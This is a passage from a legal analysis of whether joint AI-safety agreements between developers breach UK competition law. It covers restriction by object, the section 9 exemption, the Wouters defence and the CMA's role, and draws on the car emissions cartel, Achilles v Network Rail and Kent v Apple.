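Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains the Commission's reasoning. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development, as section 2 of the Competition Act 1998 does. The companies had agreed not to use the technology's full potential, and each knew that the others would not try to outdo it. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so the companies could not escape liability by claiming that they had never implemented the agreement.

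The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as a violation for the first time, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*.

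The Commission condemned only some of what the engineers had discussed. It dropped a second allegation, about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence. It also wrote to the companies listing cooperation that raised no concerns, such as discussing quality standards for AdBlue and developing a shared software platform for dosing it. For AI developers, the equivalents might be a common format for incident reports or jointly built testing software.

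### How far the comparison with AI goes

An agreed slowdown would restrict competition in a similar way to the agreement in the car case. In both, competitors agree on a limit to what their products will do, so none of them has to worry that another will go beyond it. The car case also shows that a claimant does not need a price increase to prove a breach. The decision came too late for section 60A to apply, but the CMA takes the same view in its guidance, where it considers a common understanding among competitors not to sell products that exceed legal requirements to be a restriction by object.

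The comparison is much weaker on the public interest. The car manufacturers' restraint deprived everyone of cleaner air, whereas AI developers who slow down say the public benefits because they are holding back something dangerous. The Commission could present its decision as good for both competition and the environment, but a tribunal that ruled against an AI slowdown might have to accept that competition would bring a risky model to market sooner.

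This difference probably does not change how an agreed slowdown is classified. Subscribers would still go without a better product, and *BIDS* suggests that the reason for the slowdown should be considered under the exemption. Still, the Tribunal could distinguish the car case, because the manufacturers already had the cleaning technology and chose not to use it fully, whereas developers might prove that they had no safe version of the withheld model to sell. The car decision is also less authoritative than its large fines suggest, because all three companies settled and no court had to decide whether the Commission's new approach was right.

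A safety agreement could resemble the car case much more closely if it capped safety. Suppose developers agreed on a common set of release tests and also promised not to test more strictly, or not to advertise a better safety record than their competitors. They would be avoiding competition to do better than the minimum, as the car manufacturers did, and could not point to any public benefit. A common release test should therefore set a minimum that each developer is free to exceed.

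### American companies and the British market

A claimant also has to connect the agreement with the UK. Until the end of 2024, the Chapter I prohibition applied only to agreements that companies implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. That test worked reasonably well for a foreign cartel that sold overpriced goods to British customers. It works badly when the complaint is that American companies agreed in California not to train a model, since one could argue that nothing happened in Britain.

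Section 119 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* removed most of this difficulty from 1 January 2025. The prohibition now also covers agreements implemented outside the UK if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. The extension does not apply to agreements made before that date, so a commitment from 2023 might still come under the old rule, while a pact from the summer of 2026 would come under the new one.

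The EU courts already used the same three criteria to decide when EU competition law applies to conduct abroad. Hua and Belfield expected agreements between large AI companies to meet the EU test, because the market for AI is likely to be global. The UK market is smaller than the EU's, but big enough for the effect to be substantial. If, hypothetically, two million people in the UK paid £18 a month for the affected chatbots, the agreement would affect £432 million of British trade a year. The effect would also be foreseeable, because the companies know where their subscribers live.

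Defendants would contest whether the agreement's effect in Britain was immediate. A pause in training might not affect any product for months, and the companies could argue that any effect in Britain depended on many later decisions about testing, pricing and release. An agreement not to release a finished model would have a more immediate effect. The claimant could rely on *Intel* (2017), in which the Court of Justice considered a company's strategy as a whole and did not ask whether each part of it had a substantial effect in Europe.

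The claimant may be able to avoid this argument. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if it took part in an agreed slowdown and stopped work there, the companies would be implementing the agreement in the UK. In that case, the agreement need only be one that may affect UK trade, which is easier to prove.

Even if the prohibition applies, the Tribunal also needs power over each defendant. To get permission to serve a claim on a company in the United States, the representative must show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that the claim has a recognised link with the UK, such as damage suffered there, and that the UK is the proper place for the case. British subscribers who paid in pounds for a service they used at home should usually be able to meet these requirements. In 2021 the Tribunal refused Epic Games, an American developer already suing Apple in California, permission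 to serve Apple's American parent company because Epic could not meet them.

Suing a company in the UK first can make it easier to bring American companies into the claim. If there is a real claim against a British company such as Google DeepMind, the representative can serve it without permission and then ask to add the American companies as parties to the same dispute. A claim against a sales subsidiary is less certain if the subsidiary knew nothing of the agreement, though in *Provimi* (2003) the High Court accepted as arguable that a subsidiary could be liable for carrying out its group's cartel without knowing about it. Because each participant in an infringement is normally liable for the whole loss, the claim would still be worth bringing if some American companies could not be added.

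### The four agreements in order of exposure

Hua and Belfield found significant potential conflicts between AI cooperation and competition law, but concluded that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns. They were least comfortable with commitments not to compete. They recommended that companies start cooperating early, move researchers to safety work without closing down their own AI development, and leave enough competitors outside the arrangement. Their article appeared shortly before the car emissions decision, which has made agreements to limit technical development look riskier.

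That last recommendation raises a problem that drafting cannot easily solve. A slowdown reduces the pressure to race only if most leading developers join it, but competition falls as more of them join.

The ranking below is based on each sample clause as drafted and does not account for the exemption. All four are written agreements, so the claimant would have little trouble proving coordination.

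| Exposure | Agreement | Probable type of restriction | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Agreed slowdown | By object | Showing an immediate effect in the UK if the companies pause only training abroad |
| High | Joint access refusal | By object | Showing enough effect in the UK if the excluded firm has few customers there |
| Moderate | Common release test | By effect | Proving that the test itself delayed or excluded good products |
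| Low | Research-sharing agreement | Probably none | Finding commercially sensitive information in the safety reports |

The agreed slowdown comes first because its main term restricts both output and technical development. Felstead considers a narrower arrangement under American law, in which developers pause together after a model fails a safety threshold. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as restricting output. The sample clause is harder to defend because it applies for twelve months whether or not anyone has found a danger.

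The joint access refusal is almost as open to challenge. Each company may generally choose its own customers, but competitors who agree to cut off another competitor are acting jointly against it. The CMA treats an agreement as a restriction by object if it uses a standard to exclude competitors, for example by pressing other firms not to sell products that do not comply. Withholding computing power is among the strongest forms of such pressure. The developers could reply that they wanted the excluded firm to become safer and would supply it as soon as it did. That reply would be more convincing if the rules in Annex B were objective and a small firm could afford to follow them. A cloud provider that joined the refusal could be liable even if it developed no AI models.

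A common release test is a type of industry standard, and standards often help competition. The CMA normally sees no restriction of competition if anyone affected can take part in setting the standard, the process is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms, and nobody has to follow it. The sample clause fails the last condition because it forbids release until a model passes. That does not make it unlawful, but the parties would have to assess its effects. If the developers also told each other when they expected their models to pass, they would be sharing launch dates, and their conduct would more closely resemble that of the truck manufacturers.

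The research-sharing agreement is the safest because it leaves every developer free to decide what to build and when to sell it. Most of its risk comes from incident reports on unreleased models, which could reveal a developer's plans. Authorities and courts have found restrictions by object where competitors exchanged information about future capacity, commercial strategy or a potential entrant's launch plans. A report that a released model gave dangerous advice reveals little such information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulatory attention.

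## Defending the agreement on safety grounds

Developers that have restricted competition can still defeat a damages claim if they prove that their agreement did enough good. Their main defence is the section 9 exemption. A second defence, from EU case law on rules that serve a legitimate public objective, works only for some agreements. If either defence succeeds, the whole claim fails, because nobody can recover damages for a lawful agreement.

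To qualify under section 9, an agreement must meet all four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit. Every restriction in it must be indispensable to those aims, and it must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Companies do not need prior approval, so they have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and may not find out for years whether the Tribunal agrees.

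### The burden of proof and the evidence

The *Competition Act 1998* puts the burden of proof on the developers. The leading case on how to meet it is the UK Supreme Court's *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020), in which retailers challenged the default card fees set by Mastercard and Visa. When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the shopper's bank and recovers it from the shop. The retailers argued that the default fees kept their costs high, and the card companies replied that the fees paid for benefits, such as wider use of cards.

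The Supreme Court rejected the card companies' arguments on the exemption. The companies had to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, but the Court held that weighing benefits against harm requires cogent empirical evidence. They had relied on the merchant indifference test, an economic model that estimates the fee at which a retailer would be equally happy to take a card or cash. The Court did not accept this model as a "silver bullet" (Bridge, Henderson and colleagues, *Case Comment*, 2020), and the companies still needed data to support it.

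AI developers would face the same difficulty, because much of the case for slowing down together is theoretical. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a 2013 model of an AI race in which hostility between competitors can increase the risk of disaster. Such a model could help the Tribunal follow the argument, but it would not prove that a particular agreement had made anyone safer.

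Developers would also get only one attempt to prove the exemption applies. The Supreme Court refused to let Mastercard reargue the exemption in a case that had already had a full trial on it.

### A railway safety defence that failed

The Tribunal has already heard a safety defence, in *Achilles v Network Rail*. Network Rail, which manages Britain's mainline railway infrastructure, required many of the suppliers working on its tracks to be vetted by a single scheme, RISQS, run by the Rail Safety and Standards Board. Achilles sold a competing vetting service and sued because the rule shut it out.

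Network Rail had good reason to worry about its suppliers. It had paid a £3 million fine over the Potters Bar crash of 2002, in which seven people died after a contractor failed to maintain a set of points. Its witnesses also described an accident at Tebay in 2004, when a runaway wagon with defective brakes killed four railway workers.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2019) accepted that these witnesses sincerely believed in the rule and that Network Rail made no commercial gain from it, but rejected the defence. Both sides agreed that vetting suppliers prevents accidents, but disputed whether excluding every other vetting service made the railway safer. The Tribunal found that it did not. Network Rail could have set one standard for all vetting services and monitored them, and several competing schemes already operated in construction and in Norwegian oil and gas. Network Rail appealed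 and lost. The Tribunal later awarded Achilles about £3.8 million, according to Frontier Economics' *CAT awards damages to Achilles Information Limited*.

Network Rail's own documents weakened its case. When Achilles first challenged the rule, a senior safety manager defended it in a letter that mentioned efficiency but not safety. The Tribunal did not think Network Rail had invented the safety argument, but found the letter hard to reconcile with the importance Network Rail now gave to safety. It was also unimpressed by general statements that more schemes would mean more complexity and therefore more risk, and wanted to know the "specific, practical consequences".

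AI developers would start from a weaker position than Network Rail, because a joint slowdown could save them a great deal of money. A claimant would search their messages for commercial motives, and could begin with the words "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which the plaintiffs in *Buist* attribute to Amodei's essay. Minutes that recorded a specific danger before the companies agreed on anything would be much better evidence than a safety report written after a claim was filed.

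### A three-month delay under the four conditions

Suppose several developers adopt the common release test, and one of them has a new model ready in January. The test reveals that outsiders can trick the model into sending them a user's private files. The developer takes three months to fix the fault and releases the model in April. It has two million subscribers in the UK, who pay £18 a month, and the new model would have been worth 10% more to them than the old one. Each subscriber therefore loses £1.80 a month, or £5.40 over the three months, and together they lose £10.8 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

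The developer has to show what would have happened if it had released the model in January. It could use records of similar faults in earlier models, including how many users they affected, what each incident cost and how long a repair took. If one subscriber in 200 would have suffered a leak, at an average cost of £1,200, the test prevented £12 million of harm, slightly more than the delay cost. If the leak would have affected only one subscriber in 400, the harm prevented falls to £6 million and the defence fails.

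The Tribunal would probably look beyond this one model, because the restriction applies to every model the parties make. A safety test can also delay a harmless model. If the test delayed three models like this one for three months each and only one had a real fault, the cost would be £32.4 million against the same £12 million benefit. Developers would therefore need to know how often the test raises a false alarm.

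The benefit must also come from the restriction itself. In *Achilles* the Tribunal refused to count benefits that came from vetting in general rather than from the rule that only RISQS could do it. The restriction in the release test is the promise not to release a model that fails. To prove that this promise did any good, the developer has to say that it would otherwise have released a model that leaked its customers' files. That would be embarrassing to admit in open court. It would also make the claimant's case on loss easier, because it contradicts the argument that the developer would have delayed the model anyway. Defendants can plead both arguments as alternatives, but the evidence for one will tend to undermine the other.

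Consumers must receive **a fair share** of the agreement's benefits. In *Sainsbury's* the retailers paid the fee, so the benefits had to reach them, and benefits to cardholders did not count. According to barristers' slides for the Competition Law Association, the agreement had to leave the retailers no worse off than they would have been without it.

The release test does reasonably well here, because the subscribers who waited for the model are the same people whose files it might have leaked. The tribunal would presumably compare benefits and losses for subscribers as a group, since nobody can tell which of them the leak would have hit. But if the fault affected only a version sold to banks, and ordinary subscribers also had to wait, the developer would have the same problem as the card companies, because those subscribers would bear a loss without getting the benefit. The developer could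 submit records showing which customers suffered from earlier faults, and surveys of what customers would pay for a safer model. It could also give subscribers a discount during the delay, which would reduce the loss the benefits have to cover.

An agreement fails the **indispensability** condition if the companies had a practical, less restrictive way to achieve the same benefit. In the card fee litigation, according to another set of slides for the Competition Law Association, the companies had to show that the particular level of their fee was necessary. By the same reasoning, developers would have to justify the pass mark and the length of the delay, as well as the decision to test.

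In the example, a claimant might say that the developer could have released the model in January with file access switched off. If that version had given subscribers 80% of the improvement, they would have lost only about £2.2 million, and no files would have leaked. An agreement that allowed this kind of partial release would be much easier to defend. The claimant might also suggest publishing the test results and letting customers decide, though that would do little to protect people from harm by someone else's model.

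The developers' best answer is that competition prevents any one of them from being cautious alone, so without the agreement each would release too early. Network Rail similarly predicted a "race to the bottom" in which suppliers would choose whichever vetting scheme was easiest to pass. The Tribunal replied that Network Rail could prevent this by setting a standard and monitoring compliance. That reply is less convincing for AI, because no developer can impose a standard on its competitors. Where no law requires the test, an agreement may be the only way to get every developer to take it.

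Even so, the Tribunal would expect figures. Network Rail claimed that accepting one more scheme would cost it at least £429,000 a year. The Tribunal went through the estimate item by item and found that Network Rail needed at least one extra employee, costing at most £65,000 to £85,000 a year, plus some minor technology costs. AI developers could show how many customers they lost when they alone delayed a model, or what their sales teams predicted would happen if they did.

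**No elimination of competition.** This should be the easiest condition for the release test to meet. The developers would still compete on price, speed and features, and on safety above the minimum. They could prove it with records of price cuts, new products and customers who switched. Network Rail failed this condition because its rule removed all competition to provide the vetting that suppliers needed to work on its tracks. A release test could have the same flaw if the developers allowed only one laboratory to run it.

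The agreed slowdown is harder to defend on this point. If all the leading developers stopped improving their models for a year, they might still compete on price, but they would largely stop competing on what the models can do. A joint refusal to grant access could be worse still, because it might remove a competitor.

### Whether an avoided catastrophe counts

Leaked files are an ordinary harm to customers, but people who want AI companies to slow down together often worry more about a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit everyone, while the delay would harm the developers' customers.

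Safety probably counts as a benefit under section 9, but it is harder to show that the right people receive it. The section refers to production and progress, but in *Achilles* the Tribunal considered whether the rule had reduced accidents and did not suggest that safety was the wrong kind of benefit. The Supreme Court in *Sainsbury's* followed the opinion of Advocate General Mengozzi, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, that competition law should not let companies harm consumers in one market to benefit those in another. On that reasoning, saving the lives of people who never use a chatbot would not count towards the fair share of benefits owed to those who do.

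But subscribers would also be among the people saved, so the developers could ask the Tribunal to count only the subscribers' own share of the benefit, which might be enough to offset their loss. Each subscriber in the example lost £5.40. At £2 million per life, a test makes up for that loss if it reduces a subscriber's risk of death by at least one in 370,000. Someone who put the risk of a fatal catastrophe from a new model at one in 1,000, and thought the test would remove a hundredth of that risk, would value the test at £20 per subscriber, almost four times the cost of the delay.

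The calculation is simple, but nobody can prove the numbers in it. There are no past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate, and a witness's personal estimate is hardly the empirical evidence that *Sainsbury's* requires. Developers would do better to divide the danger into steps they can measure. For a biological weapon, they could test how much a model helps people without training, how often users ask for such help, and how much less help the model gives once repaired. The Tribunal could then find that the test had prevented a real danger, even if it could not put an exact monetary value on that danger. This argument would probably work only for a restriction that depends on a test result. An agreement to pause every model for twelve months would have much less evidence to support it.

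The CMA has been more generous towards agreements that combat climate change and is willing to count their benefits to all UK consumers, but its guidance does not bind the Tribunal.

### How the Irish beef processors lost

A defendant with good intentions, and even government encouragement, must still prove all four conditions. The Irish beef processors in *BIDS* had both. A study that the Irish government jointly commissioned in 1998 recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and a ministerial task force came to similar conclusions. The ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, then planned to remove a quarter of the industry's capacity.

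In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the plan's time limits did not stop it from being a restriction by object. Companies that left the industry promised not to compete for two years and not to use their land for beef processing for five. The Court said such limits could matter, at most, under the exemption. An AI slowdown that expires after twelve months would therefore probably still be a restriction by object, although the expiry date could help the developers argue they had gone no further than necessary.

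The Court also objected to a levy on the companies that stayed. Each had to pay €11 for every animal it processed above its usual volume, which discouraged it from growing. AI developers might create a similar problem by agreeing that anyone who trains a model above a certain size must pay into a common safety fund.

After the Court's ruling, the Irish courts still had to decide whether the plan qualified for the exemption. According to the CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, an account by Ireland's competition authority, the processors withdrew their claim for exemption in January 2011, before the High Court could rule. They also agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs. The litigation had lasted more than seven years. The High Court had already considered the exemption in 2006, when it found no breach of competition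 law but did not think the plan met its conditions.

The processors wanted to make their industry more profitable, so AI developers with a public safety aim may have a more sympathetic case. The developers would still have to prove it in the same way.

### Rules that serve a legitimate objective

The second defence comes from *Wouters* (2002) and does not depend on whether customers receive a fair share. In that case, the Dutch bar had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited competition but held that it fell outside the EU prohibition, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains that the restriction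 must be inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate objective and go no further than necessary.

This defence would appeal to AI developers because they could argue that protecting the public is a legitimate objective in itself, without having to show that the benefit reaches the subscribers who wait. Both judgments are old enough that UK courts must generally follow them, and the Tribunal considered a defence of this kind in *Achilles*.

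The main limit is that the defence is not available for restrictions by object. The Court of Justice of the European Union said so in *Superleague* (2023) and repeated it in 2026, in two cases about football. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the presidents of Portuguese clubs had met by videoconference in April 2020, after the pandemic stopped the season, and announced that no club would hire a player who ended his contract because of the pandemic. This was a temporary, public agreement between competitors in an emergency, and in those respects it resembles what AI companies might agree after a serious incident.

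The judgment helps defendants somewhat. According to Clifford Chance's *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?* (2026), the Court of Justice called the clubs' agreement a "manifest restriction" but did not treat that as enough to establish a restriction by object. A court must first examine what the agreement says and the context in which the parties made it. The law firm Ashurst adds that the more obviously harmful a restriction is, the less context a court needs to consider. The Court left the final decision to the Portuguese court.

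UK courts do not have to follow these later judgments. But *BIDS*, decided in 2008, already allows the legitimate aims of a restriction by object to be considered only under the exemption, so the Tribunal would probably reach the same result. The parties could then defend the agreed slowdown and the joint access refusal only under section 9. The common release test has a better chance of avoiding that limit because it is more likely to be a restriction by effect.

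The defence would be stronger if an industry body made the rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the defence as covering agreements made under the umbrella of a professional or sporting body, and a few AI companies that met to discuss their release dates would not easily fit that description. A standards body with independent members and published rules would come closer. In *ROGON and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that a body's rules can qualify even if they affect outsiders, such as the football agents in that case. A standards body might therefore be able to defend a rule that disadvantaged developers outside it.

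The objective must also be genuine. According to Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*, the Court rejected purely economic aims, such as correcting market anomalies, in a judgment on FIFA's agent rules a week later. A developer that cited both public safety and ruinous competition as reasons for a slowdown would do better to rely on safety alone.

An agreement that meets these conditions must also be necessary, and Network Rail failed on that point. Portugal's professional body for accountants had lost an earlier case for the same reason. It had required accountants to take some of their training from the body itself to guarantee quality, but the Court of Justice held that it could have let others provide the training and monitored them.

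### Whether courts should weigh safety at all

Some competition experts think courts and regulators should not make this kind of comparison. The experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 were discussing American law, but several of their arguments apply equally well in the UK. One argued that competition agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other benefits, and warned that if safety can justify a restriction, companies will soon ask the agencies to consider other social aims too. A second pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third thought the leading developers had already shown they could not be relied on to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead.

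Others were more willing to let the law take account of safety. One thought that ordinary competition analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, preferably with some official guidance. Another admitted that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation, but still preferred existing law and suggested a standards organisation. Felstead is more worried about the effect of competition itself on safety, and argues that developers under commercial pressure may neglect precautions, and that fear of a competition case can stop them from cooperating even if the fear is unfounded.

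The objection about remit is weaker in the UK, because Parliament told the courts in section 9 to consider an agreement's benefits. The objection about expertise is more serious. In *Achilles* the Tribunal heard safety experts from both sides and made detailed findings about audits and computer systems, but railways have a long record of accidents to learn from. The Tribunal would find it far harder to decide whether an unreleased AI model would have caused a disaster.

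If the Tribunal refused to consider the danger, it would in effect treat the risk as zero, which few of the people who build AI models believe. It could avoid making its own assessment of the risk if a public authority had already decided that the restriction was necessary. An agreement required by a legal duty or a ministerial order can fall outside the prohibition.

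## Bringing a claim when the Competition and Markets Authority has not acted

A claimant can seek damages over an AI safety agreement even if the CMA has not acted, because section 47A of the Competition Act 1998 covers alleged infringements as well as proven ones. The Act also does not require the Tribunal to treat an agreement as lawful just because the CMA took no action against it. Whether the CMA has acted mainly affects how much the claimant has to prove.

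Developers can still face a private claim after the CMA has looked at their agreement and dropped the case, advised them informally, or accepted their promise to change it, though they might find any of these outcomes reassuring.

| What the CMA has done | Effect on a private claim | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Never investigated | The claimant must prove the infringement | Section 47A |
| Closed an investigation because it had other priorities | The same, but the claimant may have longer to sue | Section 47A and Schedule 8A |
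| Gave informal guidance or a comfort letter | The same, but the developers can use the CMA's opinion as evidence | None, since the CMA only promises how it will use its own powers |
| Accepted commitments without finding an infringement | The same, but the claimant can use the CMA's concerns as evidence | Sections 31A and 31B, which restrict only the CMA |
| Found an infringement | The Tribunal must accept the finding once it is final, so the claimant has to prove only the loss | Section 58A |

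### When the CMA has never investigated

The CMA may not know about an agreement, or may have more urgent cases. Its inaction is therefore poor evidence that the agreement is lawful, and a defendant who relied on it would be asking the Tribunal to guess why the CMA had not acted.

The risk also lasts for years, because Schedule 8A generally gives claimants six years to sue in England and Wales and five in Scotland. These periods start only once the infringement has ended and the claimant knows about it or could reasonably be expected to. If developers publicly agreed a slowdown in January 2027 and ended it in January 2028, English subscribers could sue until about January 2034.

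The CMA could also start an investigation after someone has filed a claim. The Tribunal might then pause the claim until the CMA finished. That would delay the claimants, but their case would be much easier if the CMA found an infringement.

### Kent v Apple: a claim that outlived the CMA's investigation

In 2025, a closed CMA investigation proved to be little defence for Apple against a collective damages claim. Apple requires iPhone and iPad users to get their apps from its App Store, and requires developers to use its payment system for most digital purchases inside those apps. It charges developers a commission, at a headline rate of 30%. The CMA opened an investigation into these terms in March 2021. Rachael Kent applied to bring a collective claim the same year, arguing that developers had passed part of the commission on to their customers.

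The CMA extended the timetable for its Apple investigation eleven times and then closed the case on 21 August 2024 "on the grounds of administrative priorities", according to the CMA's *Investigation into Apple AppStore*. It had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case against a company.

Parliament had just passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and Hausfeld's *CMA closes investigations into Apple and Google* reports that the CMA referred to its upcoming powers under that Act as new tools for regulating digital markets. This reason had little to do with the strength of the evidence. The CMA later used those powers to give Apple "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. Such rules can improve how Apple treats its customers in future, but they do not compensate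 customers for what they have already paid.

Kent's trial began in January 2025, less than five months after the CMA closed its case. She had to prove the infringement herself, but could draw on a market study of mobile ecosystems that the CMA had published in June 2022. The study found that Apple had a monopoly over app downloads on its devices and that weak competition let it charge a higher commission than it otherwise could. A market study examines how well a market works and does not decide whether anyone has broken the law.

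In October 2025 the Tribunal ruled in Kent's favour. According to the registry's summary, the Tribunal found that Apple was dominant in two markets, distributing apps on its devices and handling payments inside those apps. It also found that Apple had abused its position by shutting out competitors, tying its payment service to the App Store, and charging excessive and unfair prices.

Apple defended its restrictions partly on safety grounds, arguing that they protected users' security and privacy, but the Tribunal held that they were neither necessary nor proportionate for that purpose. The Tribunal also rejected Apple's argument that the restrictions brought efficiencies that outweighed any harm, because the restrictions eliminated effective competition. As in *Achilles*, the Tribunal was ready to decide a dispute about safety that no regulator had decided first.

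The Tribunal found that Apple's commission should have been 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for in-app payments, and that developers had passed half of the excess on to users. On a £10 app with a 30% commission, for example, Apple would have taken £3 instead of £1.75, and the user would have paid about 63p of the £1.25 excess. On a £10 in-app purchase with the same commission, the user would have paid £1 of the £2 excess.

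These small sums add up because the class has about 36 million members. *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store* (2025), a press release from Kent's law firm, Hausfeld, put the loss at around £1.5 billion. Her lawyers later calculated £1.2 billion, including interest, for a period ending in February 2024, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*.

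The exact sum was still undecided when the Tribunal made its final order in July 2026, *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2026). The Tribunal ordered Apple to pay damages with simple interest at 8% a year, plus Kent's costs, and set a timetable for the two sides to exchange calculations. Apple does not have to pay the damages until its appeals are over, unless the Tribunal orders it to pay sooner.

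Twelve days earlier, the Tribunal had refused to let Kent extend the claim by about eleven months, up to the date of the judgment. The extension would have added about £227 million before interest. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's ruling (2026) explains that claimants may seek damages up to judgment, but that Kent should have raised the point before the trial so that both sides could address what might happen afterwards. This would matter in a claim over an AI slowdown that was still in force when the trial began. The market for AI models can change a great deal in eleven months, so the Tribunal would be even less willing to assume that it had stayed the same.

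Apple may still overturn the result. The Tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025, so Apple applied to the Court of Appeal. That court listed a single hearing to decide whether to give permission and, if it does, to hear the appeal itself (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*). The hearing was due between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027 (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss*). As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no report of an outcome.

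Even if Apple won on every ground of appeal, a closed investigation would be unlikely to become a better defence. In its order refusing permission to appeal (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal considered Apple's eight grounds, which concern matters such as market definition, pricing and the calculation of the overcharge. Apple did not argue in any of them that Kent could not sue because the CMA had closed its case.

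Kent sued over abuse of dominance, so her victory does not show how the Tribunal would judge an agreement between AI developers. But section 47A covers both abuse of dominance and anticompetitive agreements, and a closed investigation has the same legal effect in either case.

A CMA investigation that ends without a decision can still help claimants, because Schedule 8A pauses the time limit for suing during the investigation and for a year after the CMA closes the case. In the slowdown example, a two-year investigation begun before the deadline would give subscribers until about January 2037 to sue.

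Claimants may also get more documents once an investigation is over. While it continues, the Tribunal cannot order companies to disclose material they prepared specially for the CMA, such as written answers to its questions. Once the CMA closes the case, the Tribunal can order them to hand over most of it.

### Asking the CMA first

Developers could ask the CMA for its view instead of waiting to see whether it objects. The CMA has set up a procedure for this in one area, environmental cooperation between competitors. Under its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), companies can show it a draft agreement, such as one to cut carbon emissions, and ask for informal advice. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies address those it raises, it does not expect to take enforcement action. If it later decides that the agreement was unlawful, it will not fine them for going ahead, provided they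 did not withhold relevant information.

The Fairtrade Foundation was among the first to use the procedure. It wanted supermarkets to make joint, longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade products, and the CMA advised that the plan was unlikely to harm competition.

Like an American business review letter, the CMA's promise covers only its own enforcement, so a company that consulted the CMA in good faith could avoid a fine and still have to pay damages.

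A company that followed the CMA's advice may avoid a fine but still be liable for damages, because the two have different purposes. Section 36 of the Competition Act 1998 allows the CMA to fine a company only if it infringed the law intentionally or negligently, and a company that relied on the CMA's advice could plausibly say it had done neither. Damages compensate the people who lost money. Claimants do not have to prove intention or negligence, and an honest mistake about the law is no defence, even if the CMA made the same mistake.

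The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 1980. The European Commission had sent comfort letters to French perfume makers that sold only through selected shops, telling them it saw no need to act against their arrangements. In *Giry and Guerlain* and related judgments, the Court held that national courts could take the letters into account but did not have to agree with them. UK courts must still generally follow these judgments, so the Tribunal would probably treat a CMA letter about an AI agreement in the same way.

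Such a letter would still be useful evidence, especially if it explained the CMA's reasoning, but its usefulness would depend on what the developers had told the CMA. If they had described a common release test that would take about a week, and the test then delayed most models by six months, a claimant would say that the CMA had approved a different agreement. The claimant might also obtain the developers' request for advice, so the developers should write it assuming that the Tribunal will read it.

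Only a change in the law would give the developers full protection from damages claims. In March 2020, the CMA said it would not take action against temporary cooperation that companies needed to deal with the pandemic, but private claims remained possible. Ministers gave supermarkets more protection by making an order that excluded certain kinds of cooperation, such as sharing information about stock levels, from the Chapter I prohibition, so that cooperation could not lead to damages claims.

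The *Green Agreements Guidance* does not cover AI safety. It is unclear whether the CMA would make a similar promise to AI developers, or what it thinks of the companies' proposals of September 2026. In November, the CMA (2026) published a statement on the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, but the statement dealt with consumer protection, not agreements between developers. Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer as a result of talks with the CMA before the launch, and the CMA offered to engage with other businesses planning such products.

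That offer suggests that the CMA is willing to discuss AI before a problem arises, which is encouraging for developers who might approach it about a safety agreement. But advising on whether all the leading developers may slow down together would be much harder than advising on how one company treats its customers, which is fairly routine. The CMA might well refuse, or attach so many conditions that its answer had little value as evidence.

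### Commitments without a finding

A company under investigation can offer to change its behaviour. If the CMA accepts formal commitments under section 31A, section 31B generally requires it to end the part of the investigation they cover without deciding whether anyone broke the law. The CMA can reopen the case in some situations, for example if the company breaks its commitments.

The CMA does not have to accept the commitments a company offers. According to Linklaters' *Let's just wait and DMCC*, it rejected Google's as insufficient in the parallel investigation into Google's app store, while Apple offered none.

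Commitments restrict only the CMA, so customers can still sue. In *Gasorba* (2017), the tenants of a Spanish petrol station challenged their contract with the oil company Repsol, although the European Commission had already accepted commitments from Repsol about such contracts. The Court of Justice held that the national court could still find the contract unlawful. It added that national courts should treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as an indication, or even initial evidence, of a breach.

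Promising the CMA to end an agreement early might therefore leave AI developers more exposed to damages claims. Suppose the CMA objected to a twelve-month slowdown and the developers promised to end it after three months. They would avoid a fine, but the CMA would have published its concerns about the agreement, and subscribers could quote those concerns in a claim for the three months already past.

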